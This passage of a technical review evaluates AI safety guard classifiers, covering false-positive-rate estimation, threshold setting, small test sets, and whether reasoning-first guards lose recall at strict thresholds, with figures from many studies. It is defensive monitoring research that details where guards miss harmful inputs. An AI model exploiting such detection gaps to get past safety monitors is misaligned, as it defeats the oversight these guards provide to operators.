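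Ties can also reverse a comparison between models. In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested models that rank search results. In BF16, a small Qwen model appeared to beat another model by 75.04 to 74.48 on a standard ranking measure. The evaluation code left tied documents in the order of the data file, where relevant documents tended to come first. Averaged over all possible orders of the tied documents, the Qwen model scored 68.38 and the other model 74.22. A guard evaluation that lists harmful inputs before benign ones and breaks ties by position would have the same bias.

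To fix this, Yang and colleagues convert the logits to FP32 just before the step that turns them into probabilities, and leave the rest of the model in BF16. This cut the gap between the best and worst possible scores for the Qwen model from 25.59 points to 1.13. However, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that very confident image classifiers lost ranking information even in FP32, and recommends 64-bit arithmetic.

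For a guard with one token per verdict, the log-odds are the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit. Computing this difference in higher precision is a quick check for ties that arose in the final step, but it can't restore information lost when the model stored its logits in BF16. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) notes that BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If both logits lie in that range, their difference can take only 81 values from 0 to 10, however precisely the evaluator subtracts them.

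### A false-positive rate of 1.5% reported as 50%

Interpolation caused a larger error in DonkeyRail's published results. The code was meant to report the FPR at a threshold of 0.5. When no input had a score of exactly 0.5, it interpolated linearly between the FPRs at the nearest thresholds on either side. But the FPR changes in steps. If no score lies between 0.4 and 0.9, every threshold between them flags the same inputs, so the FPR stays the same.

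Xiao recounted the flags directly. One version of the classifier was a decision stump, which asks one yes-or-no question about one feature. Its reported FPR was 50.0036%, but it flagged only 23 of 1,500 benign texts, or 1.53%. An error this large is possible because a stump can output only two scores. A threshold at the higher score flags 1.53% of benign texts and a threshold at the lower score flags all of them, so a line between these two rates passes through roughly 50% near the middle.

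The other errors that Xiao describes were smaller. For a classifier with three features, the reported FPR was 2.16% and the correct one was 1.93%. Recounting changed the FPR in 19 of 21 configurations, and changed either the FPR or the recall in all 21. AUROC stayed the same because it depends only on the ranking, so it did not reveal the errors.

Interpolating along the threshold axis differs from the interpolation in the table above, which draws a line between two ROC points and reads off recall at the chosen FPR. A rule that flags some cases at random can achieve that recall, but no decision rule corresponds to a line drawn along the threshold axis.

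### How sure can an evaluator be of a low FPR?

If a threshold fixed in advance flags 10 of 1,000 new benign inputs, the estimated FPR is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. A threshold chosen to flag 10 of 1,000 has a similarly uncertain true FPR.

That uncertainty also makes recall uncertain, because ROC curves are often steep at low FPRs. Guard A in the previous section caught 45% of harmful inputs at a 1% FPR. On the straight-line curve assumed there, its recall would be about 23% if the threshold's true FPR were 0.5%, and 48% if it were 1.8%. Sampling error from 1,000 harmful inputs adds only about three percentage points either way. An evaluator with a fixed labelling budget may therefore learn more from extra benign inputs than from extra harmful ones.

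Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, developed a way to set a threshold with a guarantee on the FPR. Neyman-Pearson classification keeps one kind of error below a limit while making the other as rare as possible. In a simulation, they drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points and set a threshold for each so that the FPR in that data set was at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR over several parts of the data, did no better.

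Their solution is to leave a margin. Suppose a threshold flags $k$ of the $n$ benign inputs in the threshold-setting set. Its true FPR can exceed $\alpha$ only if at most $k$ of those inputs came from the top-scoring share $\alpha$ of all benign inputs. The probability of that is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

The evaluator picks the largest $k$ that keeps this below a tolerated risk $\delta$, such as 5%. For a true FPR of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the formula gives these limits:

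| Benign inputs in the threshold-setting set | False alarms allowed | FPR in that set |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% |
| 473 | 1 | 0.21% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% |

With $k=0$, the sum is $(1-\alpha)^n$, so the set needs $n \geq \log\delta/\log(1-\alpha)$ inputs. The minimum is 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%. At these sizes the threshold has to be above every benign score, so a single benign input with an unusually high score can sharply reduce recall. With a larger set, a less extreme threshold can give the same guarantee.

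*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) offers an alternative for small samples, using a mesothelioma data set as its example. A 5% limit needs 59 left-out cases from the class whose errors matter most, but the data set had only 31 cases from that class in total. The paper avoids this minimum by using linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that each class follows a bell-shaped distribution. That assumption would be risky for a guard's scores, because scores clustered at 0 and 1 are far from bell-shaped.

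Estimating an FPR accurately takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a relative error $r$ with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about $1.96^2(1-p)/(pr^2)$ benign inputs. With $r = 0.2$, that is about 9,500 inputs for a rate of 1% and about 96,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

### Two small benign sets

Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, reports a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.42% for a guard that screens questions about Chinese law and compliance. The guard flagged 1 of 238 benign questions, and Chen gives a 95% interval of 0.07% to 2.34%. A second model in the paper had an FPR of 0.00%, a difference of one question. Even with no false alarms in 238 questions, the true FPR could be as high as 1.25% at 95% confidence. In a live test, the system flagged none of 48 benign questions, which is compatible with a true FPR of about 6%.

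The data support Chen's comparison with an older statistical classifier, which flagged 14 of the 238 questions. The interval for its FPR runs from 3.52% to 9.61% and doesn't overlap with the new guard's. The new guard clearly raises fewer false alarms on this kind of question, but 238 questions are too few to establish that its FPR is below 1%.

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a system that screens plans for editing genomes. One part of the evaluation used a classifier to separate stand-ins for toxic proteins from harmless ones. The test set had 362 harmless sequences, so each false alarm adds 0.276 percentage points to the FPR, which therefore cannot be exactly 1%. Three false alarms give an FPR of 0.829% and a recall of 70.95%, while four give 1.105% and 72%. Ali and colleagues report the second result as the nearest available to 1% and give the actual FPR beside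 it. An operator whose FPR must not exceed 1% would need the threshold that gives three false alarms.

The choice between three and four false alarms hardly affects recall here, but the interval around the 72% recall runs from 43% to 89%. Treating the 482 toxic stand-ins as independent and the threshold as exact would give an interval of 68% to 76%. Ali and colleagues instead resampled whole clusters of similar sequences, because a classifier that misses one sequence will probably miss its close relatives. For another version of the classifier, which had a recall of 54%, the interval was 2% to 91%. They explain that they chose the threshold again in every resample and had too few harmless sequences to estimate it precisely. That version's AUROC was 0.985, with an interval of only 0.973 to 0.993.

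All the sample sizes above assume independent inputs. In a separate test, BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1.03% on its false-positive rate if the plans are independent. But the researchers generated all of them from three templates, and 280 differed only in the name of a gene. Counting only the three templates as independent inputs raises the upper limit to 63.2%. A benign test set for a chatbot guard has the same weakness if a model wrote thousands of its prompts from a few dozen patterns.

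## Do guards lose recall at strict thresholds when they reason first?

On safety classification, guards usually lose recall at strict thresholds when they reason first. The main evidence comes from Chegini and colleagues at Apple (EACL 2026), who ran the same models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning first lowered average recall at a 1% FPR for all nine models they tested on safety, by 2 to 26 percentage points. On hallucination detection, a related task, reasoning often helped when the false-positive limit was looser.

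### One model, two modes

Each model judged every input twice, once writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict (reasoning mode) and once giving the verdict immediately (direct mode). In both modes, the harm score came from the probabilities of the verdict tokens. The models fall into three groups that differ in how reasoning is switched on or off.

- Five are general-purpose models: Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. One prompt asks for reasoning followed by a classification, the other for a classification only.
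- Three are models built to reason: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They reason by default, so the researchers suppressed it by starting the output with an empty thinking block.
- The rest are fine-tuned. For safety, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on the GuardReasoner data, in which every label comes with written reasoning. For hallucinations they used Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, two existing detectors.

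Four of the nine safety evaluations use prompts (ToxicChat, WildGuardTest, AegisSafetyTest and OpenAI Moderation), and five use responses (WildGuardTest again, HarmBench, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and the XSTest responses). The nine sets together contain 8,474 benign and 5,548 harmful inputs. The six hallucination sets come from the HaluBench collection. Averages weight each set by its size.

Both modes use the same weights, so differences in model size or training data can't explain the gap. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. The fine-tuned guard learned from examples that included reasoning, so it wasn't trained to answer directly, as its direct mode requires. For the general-purpose models, the two prompts also contain different examples.

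### The fine-tuned guard

With reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B guard classified 80.6% of the safety inputs correctly. Without it, the figure was 76.9%. By that measure reasoning is worth having. At fixed false-positive rates the order reverses:

| Highest FPR allowed | Recall with reasoning | Recall without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
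| 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |

At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning mode had 80.6% accuracy and 76.9% recall, and it flagged 15.3% of benign inputs. By coincidence, the direct mode's accuracy was also 76.9%.

In the first section's example, with 10,000 harmful requests among 10 million, a recall of 40.0% would mean catching 4,000 of them, and 13.8% would mean 1,380. At its default threshold the reasoning mode would catch 7,690, but it would flag about 1.5 million harmless requests instead of 99,900. (This assumes that the rates carry over from the benchmarks, which they may well not.)

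The direct mode had higher recall than the reasoning mode at 1% FPR on all nine safety sets. On ToxicChat, the direct mode caught 63.0% of harmful prompts and the reasoning mode caught 27.3%. On WildGuardTest's prompts, the direct mode caught 60.2% and the reasoning mode 23.7%. Both modes had low recall on SafeRLHF, where the direct mode caught 13.0% and the reasoning mode 1.9%.

HarmBench is the most extreme case. With reasoning, the guard flagged 44.1% of the benign responses at its default threshold and caught 89.0% of the harmful ones. When the false-positive rate was limited to 5%, it caught only 0.4% of the harmful responses, compared with 52.7% in direct mode.

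At looser false-positive limits, the reasoning mode overtakes the non-reasoning mode on a few test sets. At 5% FPR, its recall was higher on AegisSafetyTest (73.7% against 61.6%) and on WildGuardTest's responses (45.2% against 37.4%). An operator who can accept a 5% FPR and whose traffic resembles those two sets would have some reason to prefer reasoning.

Training on written reasoning widened the gap between recall with and without reasoning. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's recall at 1% FPR was 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without. Fine-tuning lowered recall with reasoning to 13.8% and raised recall without it to 40.0%. So the model learned something useful about harm from the training data, but this improved its recall at the strict threshold only when it skipped the reasoning.

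### Why accuracy favoured reasoning

Part of the accuracy gain from reasoning comes from the default threshold of 0.5. On the OpenAI Moderation prompts, the fine-tuned guard was 81.4% accurate with reasoning and 66.6% without. But its AUROC was 0.921 with reasoning and 0.950 without, so it was better at ranking harmful prompts above benign ones when it didn't reason. Its accuracy was lower in that mode because 0.5 was a poor threshold for those scores.

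Moving the threshold removes the apparent advantage. The reported rates imply that about 31% of these prompts are harmful. At a 5% FPR, the direct mode's recall is 74.9%, which gives an accuracy of

$$0.31 \times 0.749 + 0.69 \times 0.95 \approx 0.89.$$

The same calculation gives 83% for the reasoning mode. On ToxicChat, where about 13% of the prompts are harmful, the direct mode would be about 94% accurate at a 1% FPR. The reasoning mode was 92.6% accurate at its default threshold. Someone who cares only about accuracy should therefore try another threshold before turning on reasoning.

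Chegini and colleagues also counted how many verdicts changed when two of the general-purpose models reasoned first. Reasoning removed 1,340 of Qwen2.5-14B's flags and added only 78. Of the removed flags, 860 were false alarms and 480 were correct. The model's FPR fell from 20.8% to 11.3% and its recall from 79.9% to 71.7%, much as they would with a higher threshold.

Reasoning first also led Llama-3-8B to flag less, but its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.7%. It withdrew 705 false alarms and 998 correct flags. The paper wrongly presents these counts as an illustration of how reasoning raises accuracy.

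### How the gap varies between models

In this table, each pair of figures gives the result with reasoning first and without reasoning second.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8% / 54.5% | 0.733 / 0.801 | 3.6% / 21.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% / 80.0% | 0.852 / 0.882 | 29.5% / 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% / 78.6% | 0.855 / 0.876 | 21.7% / 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9% / 79.4% | 0.886 / 0.885 | 30.4% / 32.6% |
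| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% / 80.5% | 0.882 / 0.879 | 24.1% / 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% / 80.4% | 0.858 / 0.872 | 8.1% / 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% / 81.7% | 0.881 / 0.889 | 16.1% / 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 80.2% / 81.9% | 0.880 / 0.894 | 22.3% / 39.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% / 76.9% | 0.855 / 0.884 | 13.8% / 40.0% |

Reasoning first improves accuracy for seven of the nine models, AUROC for two, and recall at 1% FPR for none. Accuracy is therefore far more misleading than AUROC about recall at this threshold. The paper says in a figure caption that reasoning generally improves AUROC, but this is true only of its hallucination results.

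The change in AUROC is a poor predictor of how much recall is lost, however. Reasoning lowered AUROC by 0.030 for the original Llama-3-8B and 0.029 for the fine-tuned version, but recall at 1% FPR fell by 2.3 points for the original and 26.2 points for the fine-tuned version. For Qwen2.5-32B, AUROC was slightly higher with reasoning, while recall at 1% FPR was 12 points lower.

The three models built to reason lost between 17.6 and 23.7 points. Of the five general-purpose models, only the smallest lost as much. Training a model to reason at length may make the loss worse, and the fine-tuned guard's result is consistent with that. This comparison can't establish it, though, because the groups also differ in the rest of their training and in how the researchers turned the reasoning off.

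On safety, the direct mode still had higher average recall than reasoning first for all nine models at the looser limits of 3% and 5% FPR. The tables also report results at 15% FPR for the five general-purpose models. At that limit, the direct mode had higher average recall for four of them, and the two modes tied at 78.1% for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Where reasoning wins

In the paper's tables, reasoning gave higher recall at 1% FPR in 10 of 81 pairs of model and dataset (nine models on nine safety sets). These are exceptions to the published text, which describes recall at 1% FPR as consistently lower with reasoning across all models and datasets. The title also became firmer, from "Can Hurt Recall" in the first version to "Hurts Recall" in the published one.

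Four of the ten are from Llama-3-8B and three are from Qwen2.5-14B. On WildGuardTest's prompts, Qwen2.5-14B caught 52.3% with reasoning and 44.3% without, while Llama-3-8B caught 54.6% with reasoning and 49.7% without. Qwen2.5-14B's advantage from reasoning nearly disappeared at 3% FPR (64.2% against 63.9%), and at 5% the two modes were level.

Some of the other exceptions come from too few examples to mean much. K2-Think leads on the XSTest responses by 92.3% to 91.0%, a difference of one response out of 78. It leads by much more on AegisSafetyTest, 40.9% to 28.4%, but the published rates are consistent with a set of only 127 benign prompts, so a 1% FPR allows one false alarm. A threshold that flags one of 127 benign prompts could have a true FPR above 4%.

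### Hallucination detection

In the hallucination task, a model sees a question, some retrieved text and an answer, and has to decide whether the text supports the answer. A false positive is a supported answer that the model flags. All ten models had higher average recall at 1% FPR without reasoning, as in the safety task. But average recall was higher with reasoning for two of the models at 3% FPR, five at 5% and eight at 15%.

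The averages conceal large differences between sets. These are the results for QwQ-32B, again with reasoning first and without reasoning second:

| Test set | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 15% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 45.9% / 66.2% | 87.3% / 86.6% |
| PubMedQA | 23.6% / 54.0% | 89.6% / 93.4% |
| CovidQA | 70.6% / 26.6% | 96.6% / 86.2% |
| FinanceBench | 15.8% / 10.2% | 92.0% / 29.6% |
| DROP | 6.4% / 7.0% | 47.6% / 21.8% |
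| RAGTruth | 10.6% / 14.4% | 72.5% / 63.1% |
| Weighted average | 39.2% / 51.8% | 84.8% / 77.4% |

On CovidQA, reasoning improved recall by 44 points even at a 1% FPR. Chegini and colleagues point out that the reasoning mode already made few false alarms on this dataset, with a default FPR of 2.4%, so a small change in the threshold was enough to bring the FPR below 1%. K2-Think and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 also did far better with reasoning on CovidQA.

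FinanceBench has questions about company finances, and DROP has questions that require steps such as counting or arithmetic. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B was 60.2% accurate on FinanceBench and 54.7% on DROP, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With reasoning, it was 89.5% and 80.4% accurate. Reasoning may help because the model has to work out the correct answer before it can check the one it was given. Deciding whether a request is harmful rarely requires a calculation, so written reasoning may help less.

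HaluEval makes up about two-thirds of the examples, so it dominates the weighted average. If each set counts equally instead, QwQ-32B's average recall at 1% FPR is 28.8% with reasoning and 29.7% without, which shrinks the gap from 12.6 points to 0.9. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 goes from 16.3 points worse with reasoning to 0.2 points better. On the safety sets, reasoning still lowers average recall under equal weighting, from 36.1% to 9.1% for QwQ-32B and from 42.6% to 12.1% for the fine-tuned guard.

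Lynx-8B is a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, and its recall at 1% FPR was higher than its base model's by 14.5 points with reasoning and 17.5 points without. So fine-tuning does not always cause the recall loss seen in the safety guard.

On FinanceBench, Lynx-70B's AUROC and all its recall figures are identical to those of Lynx-8B, although its accuracy with reasoning is 11.5 points higher. Somebody probably copied the smaller model's results into the larger model's row.

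### How firm are the safety figures?

The direction of the safety result is much more certain than its size. In another part of the study, the researchers used a different prompt, which asked QwQ-32B for a confidence from 0 to 100 as well as a label. When scores were still calculated from the verdict tokens, average recall at 1% FPR with reasoning was 16.8%, twice the 8.1% under the first prompt. Recall without reasoning hardly changed (30.6%, from 31.7%). The gap shrank from 23.6 points to 13.8, but the direct mode still led on all nine sets. Reasoning came out ahead only when the score was the model's stated confidence, and recall was then low in both modes.

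Recall changed even more on individual test sets. The second prompt raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning on the XSTest responses from 25.6% to 73.1%. Recall in the direct mode also changed, falling from 24.9% to 10.6% on HarmBench. A figure such as 8.1% therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the test sets, and an operator shouldn't expect to reproduce it with another prompt.

In the published version, Chegini and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-32B on three data sets with the labels "Safe" and "Unsafe" written in all capitals and in all lowercase. The direct mode had higher recall every time. They describe the variation within each mode as minimal, typically 0.5 to 5 points, which is fair for the difference between the two new formats. But on BeaverTails, recall with reasoning rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 19.7% with capitals and 18.0% with lowercase, which roughly halved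 the gap between the modes.

Recall also varies without any deliberate change. QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat with reasoning is 19.3% in the main results, but 21.5% in the baseline of a later prompting experiment, which leaves out the added instruction. K2-Think's recall is 31.8% in the main results and 35.9% in that baseline. The paper doesn't give confidence intervals, so differences of a few points between modes are hard to interpret, including the average gaps of about 2 points for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

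Small test sets add to the uncertainty. Judging by the published rates, HarmBench allows only three false alarms at a 1% FPR, the same number as the XSTest responses. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B caught 13.2% of HarmBench's harmful responses at a 1% FPR and 33.7% at 3%, which allows about six more false alarms. At a 0.1% FPR, the problem affects all nine sets, which together allow at most eight false alarms. The fine-tuned guard's 3.7% and 19.8% therefore depend on a handful of benign inputs.

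Still, the overall result doesn't look like an accident. Noise from small sets should favour each mode about equally often, but the direct mode did better in 71 of the 81 comparisons. The gap was also large on the bigger sets. For the fine-tuned guard, it was 36 points on ToxicChat and 22 on BeaverTails.

Label errors are harder to rule out. Reasoning may help a guard recognise a harmful input that the annotators marked as benign. If the guard then gives that input a high score, the evaluation counts a false positive, and a few such cases are enough to raise the score threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. The study doesn't recheck the labels of the highest-scoring benign inputs, so some of the apparent loss in recall could come from these errors. Their effect would have to be large to explain a fall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

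Chegini and colleagues note that they tested a limited range of models and benchmarks, with fixed prompts, decoding settings and context length. They attribute the loss of recall to reasoning that pushes scores to the extremes, and they try several remedies, including averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. The closest thing to a newer replication is *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), which also reports far higher recall at a strict FPR for a small label-only guard than for a reasoning guard. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's steep loss of recall in the comparison by Ovalle and colleagues also suggests that reasoning hurts recall, but they didn't run the model without reasoning, so something else may be the cause.

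Some newer evidence favours reasoning. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether language models can spot corrupted citations in legal documents, a task closer to hallucination detection than to safety classification. On the hardest corruptions in the CLERC set, GPT-5.4 caught 48.5% without reasoning and 59.8% with high reasoning effort, while its FPR fell from 15.6% to 13.1%. On the BriefMe set, recall rose from 64.0% to 82.0% and the FPR barely changed (14.6% to 14.4%).

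Reasoning improved both measures at once, so a shift in the threshold can't explain the gain. But these are default verdicts with an FPR of 13% to 16%, about where reasoning also tended to do better in the older hallucination tests. They don't show what would happen at a 1% FPR. The lowest FPR of any model in the comparison, from Claude Opus 4.6, was 4.1% on CLERC and 5.4% on BriefMe.

Most recent work on guards that reason doesn't answer this question because it reports F1, which doesn't show recall at a strict threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a narrow F1 lead for reasoning guards on some sets of responses. Work on guards with latent reasoning, which perform intermediate steps in the model's internal vectors instead of writing them out, also reports F1. *RealGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 95.65 on the jailbreak set WildJailbreak, 7.18 points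 above an earlier latent-reasoning guard of the same size, and cuts the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of at least 81.8.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports an FPR of 4.0% and a recall of 95.5% for its guard on XSTest. That FPR is four times a 1% limit, so the guard's recall at 1% is unknown.

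## What is a fair comparison between guards with and without reasoning?

A fair comparison changes whether a guard reasons and keeps everything else the same. This is hard to arrange, and published estimates of the effect of reasoning range from a gain of more than 20 F1 points to a loss of 29. Part of that range comes from how the comparisons were designed.

### Three designs

One option is to switch reasoning off in a trained guard, as Chegini and colleagues did. This keeps the weights the same, but a guard that learned only to reason may do badly without it simply because it was not trained to answer directly.

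Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) found in *DynaGuard* that switching off reasoning in the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner lowered its average F1 on safety benchmarks from 81.5 to 75.1. Guards trained to answer both with and without reasoning lose far less. Hoover and colleagues trained one such guard, DynaGuard. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained another in *Safety Through Reasoning*, using half of the examples for each mode, and Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a third in *AdaGuard*.

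| Guard | Modes practised in training | F1 with reasoning | F1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | Reasoning only | 81.5 | 75.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B | Both | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| Dual-mode guard of Sreedhar and colleagues | Both | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| AdaGuard | Both | 90.0 | 89.8 |

The averages cover different test sets, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. They suggest that most of GuardReasoner's loss comes from not having been trained to answer directly. Chegini and colleagues' result is therefore more striking, because their fine-tuned guard had not been trained to answer directly either, yet its recall at a 1% FPR was higher when it did so (40.0%) than when it reasoned first (13.8%). Their result doesn't show what recall a guard trained to answer directly would have had.

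In a same-base comparison, the researcher trains two guards from one base model on the same examples. One learns to write reasoning and then a verdict, and the other learns to write only the verdict. Each guard then works in the mode it was trained for, so neither is at a disadvantage from being tested in an unfamiliar one.

However, this design combines the effect of training on reasoning with the effect of writing it in use. The reasoning in the training data usually comes from a much larger model, such as GPT-4o for GuardReasoner, so it contains information that the labels lack. A guard might benefit from learning this material even if it never writes any reasoning in use. The guard in *DT-Guard* (2026), for example, trains on written reasoning but outputs only the user's intent, the category of harm and the verdict. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) trains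 a latent-reasoning guard on GuardReasoner's own data to allow a fair comparison with written reasoning.

Comparing finished guards is the easiest approach, and it helps someone choosing which one to install. But it can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the guards also differ in architecture, size, training data and objective.

### GuardReasoner's gains

The best-known evidence for reasoning comes from Liu and colleagues, who released GuardReasoner in January 2025. Their largest guard had an average F1 of 84.09 over three tasks (detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals), compared with 63.25 for Llama Guard 3. This is a product comparison, and the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The gap was widest on refusals, at 33.64 points, but Llama Guard 3 was built only to judge whether text is safe, not to detect refusals. WildGuard, a label-only guard with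 7 billion parameters, handles all three tasks and scored 81.96, which cuts GuardReasoner's lead from 20.84 points to 2.13.

Liu and colleagues also had human annotators recheck a sample of GuardReasoner's apparent errors while showing them its verdicts and explanations. After the corrections, GuardReasoner 8B's F1 on prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.47 to 69.37. Some of the original labels were surely wrong. But annotators who recheck only one guard's errors will mostly find labels whose correction raises that guard's score, so the wider gap is weak evidence that GuardReasoner is better.

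Their same-base comparison is more informative. They trained Llama models of three sizes on the same source data with and without reasoning, and these are the average F1 scores before GuardReasoner's second round of training:

| Base model | Labels only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 74.71 | 81.01 |
| 3B | 72.74 | 81.94 |
| 8B | 67.48 | 83.34 |

(The 1B label-only guard's scores on the three tasks average 72.28, so at least one published figure in that row is wrong.)

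The label-only guards got worse as the models got larger, a sign that something went wrong in their training. When Liu and colleagues trained the 8B model on the WildGuard data alone, it scored 78.89 without reasoning. Adding three more data sets cut its F1 on refusals from 87.65 to 56.57, perhaps because those sets lack proper refusal labels. The big gains from reasoning came where the label-only guard was unusually weak. On harmful responses, where the 8B label-only guard did well, reasoning raised F1 only from 79.75 to 80.03. On harmful prompts, it raised the 3B model's score from 78.05 to 80.00.

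### Shorter reasoning and less data

Sreedhar and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using Llama-3.1-8B as the base model both with and without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. F1 on safety benchmarks was 84.1 with reasoning and 83.2 without. Reasoning helped most on the OpenAI Moderation prompts (79.3 against 72.4) and the XSTest responses (93.8 against 87.9), but it hurt on the Aegis responses (77.0 against 81.2). The standard deviation between repeated generations was usually below 0.5 points. This measures the randomness of the guard's output, but not how much the scores would change with retraining.

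The reasoning didn't need to be long. A guard trained to write one sentence of reasoning, about 15 tokens, scored 84.1, the same as the guard whose training examples averaged about 300 tokens of reasoning.

The dual-mode guard helps separate the effect of training on reasoning from the effect of writing the reasoning out before answering. It scored 84.7 when it answered directly and 84.6 when it reasoned first, while the guard trained only on labels scored 83.2. For this model, the benefit on standard benchmarks seems to come from training. With Gemma-3-4B, writing the reasoning out also helped. The label-only guard scored 80.7, and the dual-mode guard scored 81.6 without reasoning and 83.0 with it.

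Sreedhar and colleagues also describe reasoning guards as more data-efficient. Their reasoning guard scored 84.2 after training on 5,000 examples, as good as with the full set. With 500 examples it reached 82.8, but only after 50 passes through the data. In a separate experiment with the usual schedule, guards trained on 500 examples averaged 74.6, below the base model's 77.4 before any safety training.

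Label-only guards weren't trained on the small subsets, so the results don't show which kind of guard needs less data. Label-only guards may also need much less data than they usually get. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, a label-only encoder trained on a quarter of GuardReasoner's data lost only about 1.5 points of F1.

### A same-base comparison with no gain

That paper, which Dongbin Na published in June 2026, contains the most direct challenge to GuardReasoner. Na trained one version of Llama-3.2-1B on GuardReasoner's data with the reasoning and another with the verdicts alone, using the same data, optimiser and schedule for both. Over three training runs each, with different random seeds, the mean F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

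Liu and colleagues had reported 81.01 with reasoning for a model of the same size, close to Na's figure. But their label-only guard scored 74.71, while Na's scored 81.42. The simplest explanation is that GuardReasoner's gain at this size came mostly from a poor label-only baseline.

Na reports a standard deviation of at most 0.4 between seeds. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.9 points either way, so reasoning could still raise F1 by up to 0.8 points. That would be a small gain for writing a few hundred tokens per verdict.

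Na repeated the comparison on T5-base, an older model with 220 million parameters, where reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97. Na treats this only as supporting evidence, because a weakness in how this type of model generates long text could explain the drop.

The way reasoning guards are trained also complicates the comparison. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* points out that the usual training objective averages the error over every token, so long reasoning reduces the verdict's influence on training. According to Liu and colleagues, the 1B GuardReasoner writes about 254 tokens per input and its label-only counterpart about 19. The verdicts therefore make up less than a tenth of what the reasoning guard learns to write. The framework instead averages the error separately within the reasoning, the label, the explanation and the formatting, then takes a weighted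 sum. A reasoning guard trained this way might have done better in Na's test.

Na concludes that reasoning brings no measurable gain at either 1.24 or 3 billion parameters when the base model is held fixed. The experiments support this only for the smaller model, because at 3 billion parameters Na compared the released GuardReasoner-3B, which scored 82.50, with an encoder rather than a label-only guard built on the same base.

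That encoder, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters and reads the input once. It scored 82.90, slightly above the released GuardReasoner-1B (82.05). Because the two differ in architecture and pretraining, Na claims only that a small label-only guard is sufficient for these benchmarks, and the result supports that claim well.

### Recall and label noise

At a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful inputs and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. But this compares two products that differ in more than reasoning. LeanGuard is an encoder whose score comes from a classification layer, while the reasoning guard is a language model three times its size whose score comes from the probability of a verdict token. Any of these differences could affect the ranking of the highest-scoring benign inputs. Na trained the right counterpart, the label-only Llama-3.2-1B, but doesn't report its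 recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

The result points in the same direction as that of Chegini and colleagues, who held the weights fixed. Together, the two studies make it likely that a properly trained label-only guard would outperform a reasoning guard at a strict threshold. The missing experiment would compare guards trained from the same base model at 1% FPR, each run in the mode it was trained in.

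Na's claim about label noise has much less support. To simulate annotation errors, Na corrupted a share of LeanGuard's training labels at random. F1 fell from 83.04 with clean labels to 82.16, 81.54 and 80.56 with 10%, 20% and 30% corrupted. (The 83.04 is from a single run, so it differs from 82.90.) A label-only T5 model fell faster, from 80.02 to 75.43. LeanGuard tolerates random errors well, but Na trained no reasoning guard on corrupted labels, so the test can't show that reasoning guards are less robust.

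Na argues that reasoning would not correct such errors, because the guard usually reaches its verdict before it reasons. That is plausible, but to test it directly, a researcher would have to decide what reasoning to attach to a wrong label. If the researcher flips the label and keeps the original reasoning, the guard learns from examples whose reasoning contradicts their labels. If a larger model writes new reasoning to justify the wrong label, the examples are consistent but misleading. The second approach is closer to practice, since GPT-4o was given the labels when it wrote GuardReasoner's reasoning.

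### Guards for images and text

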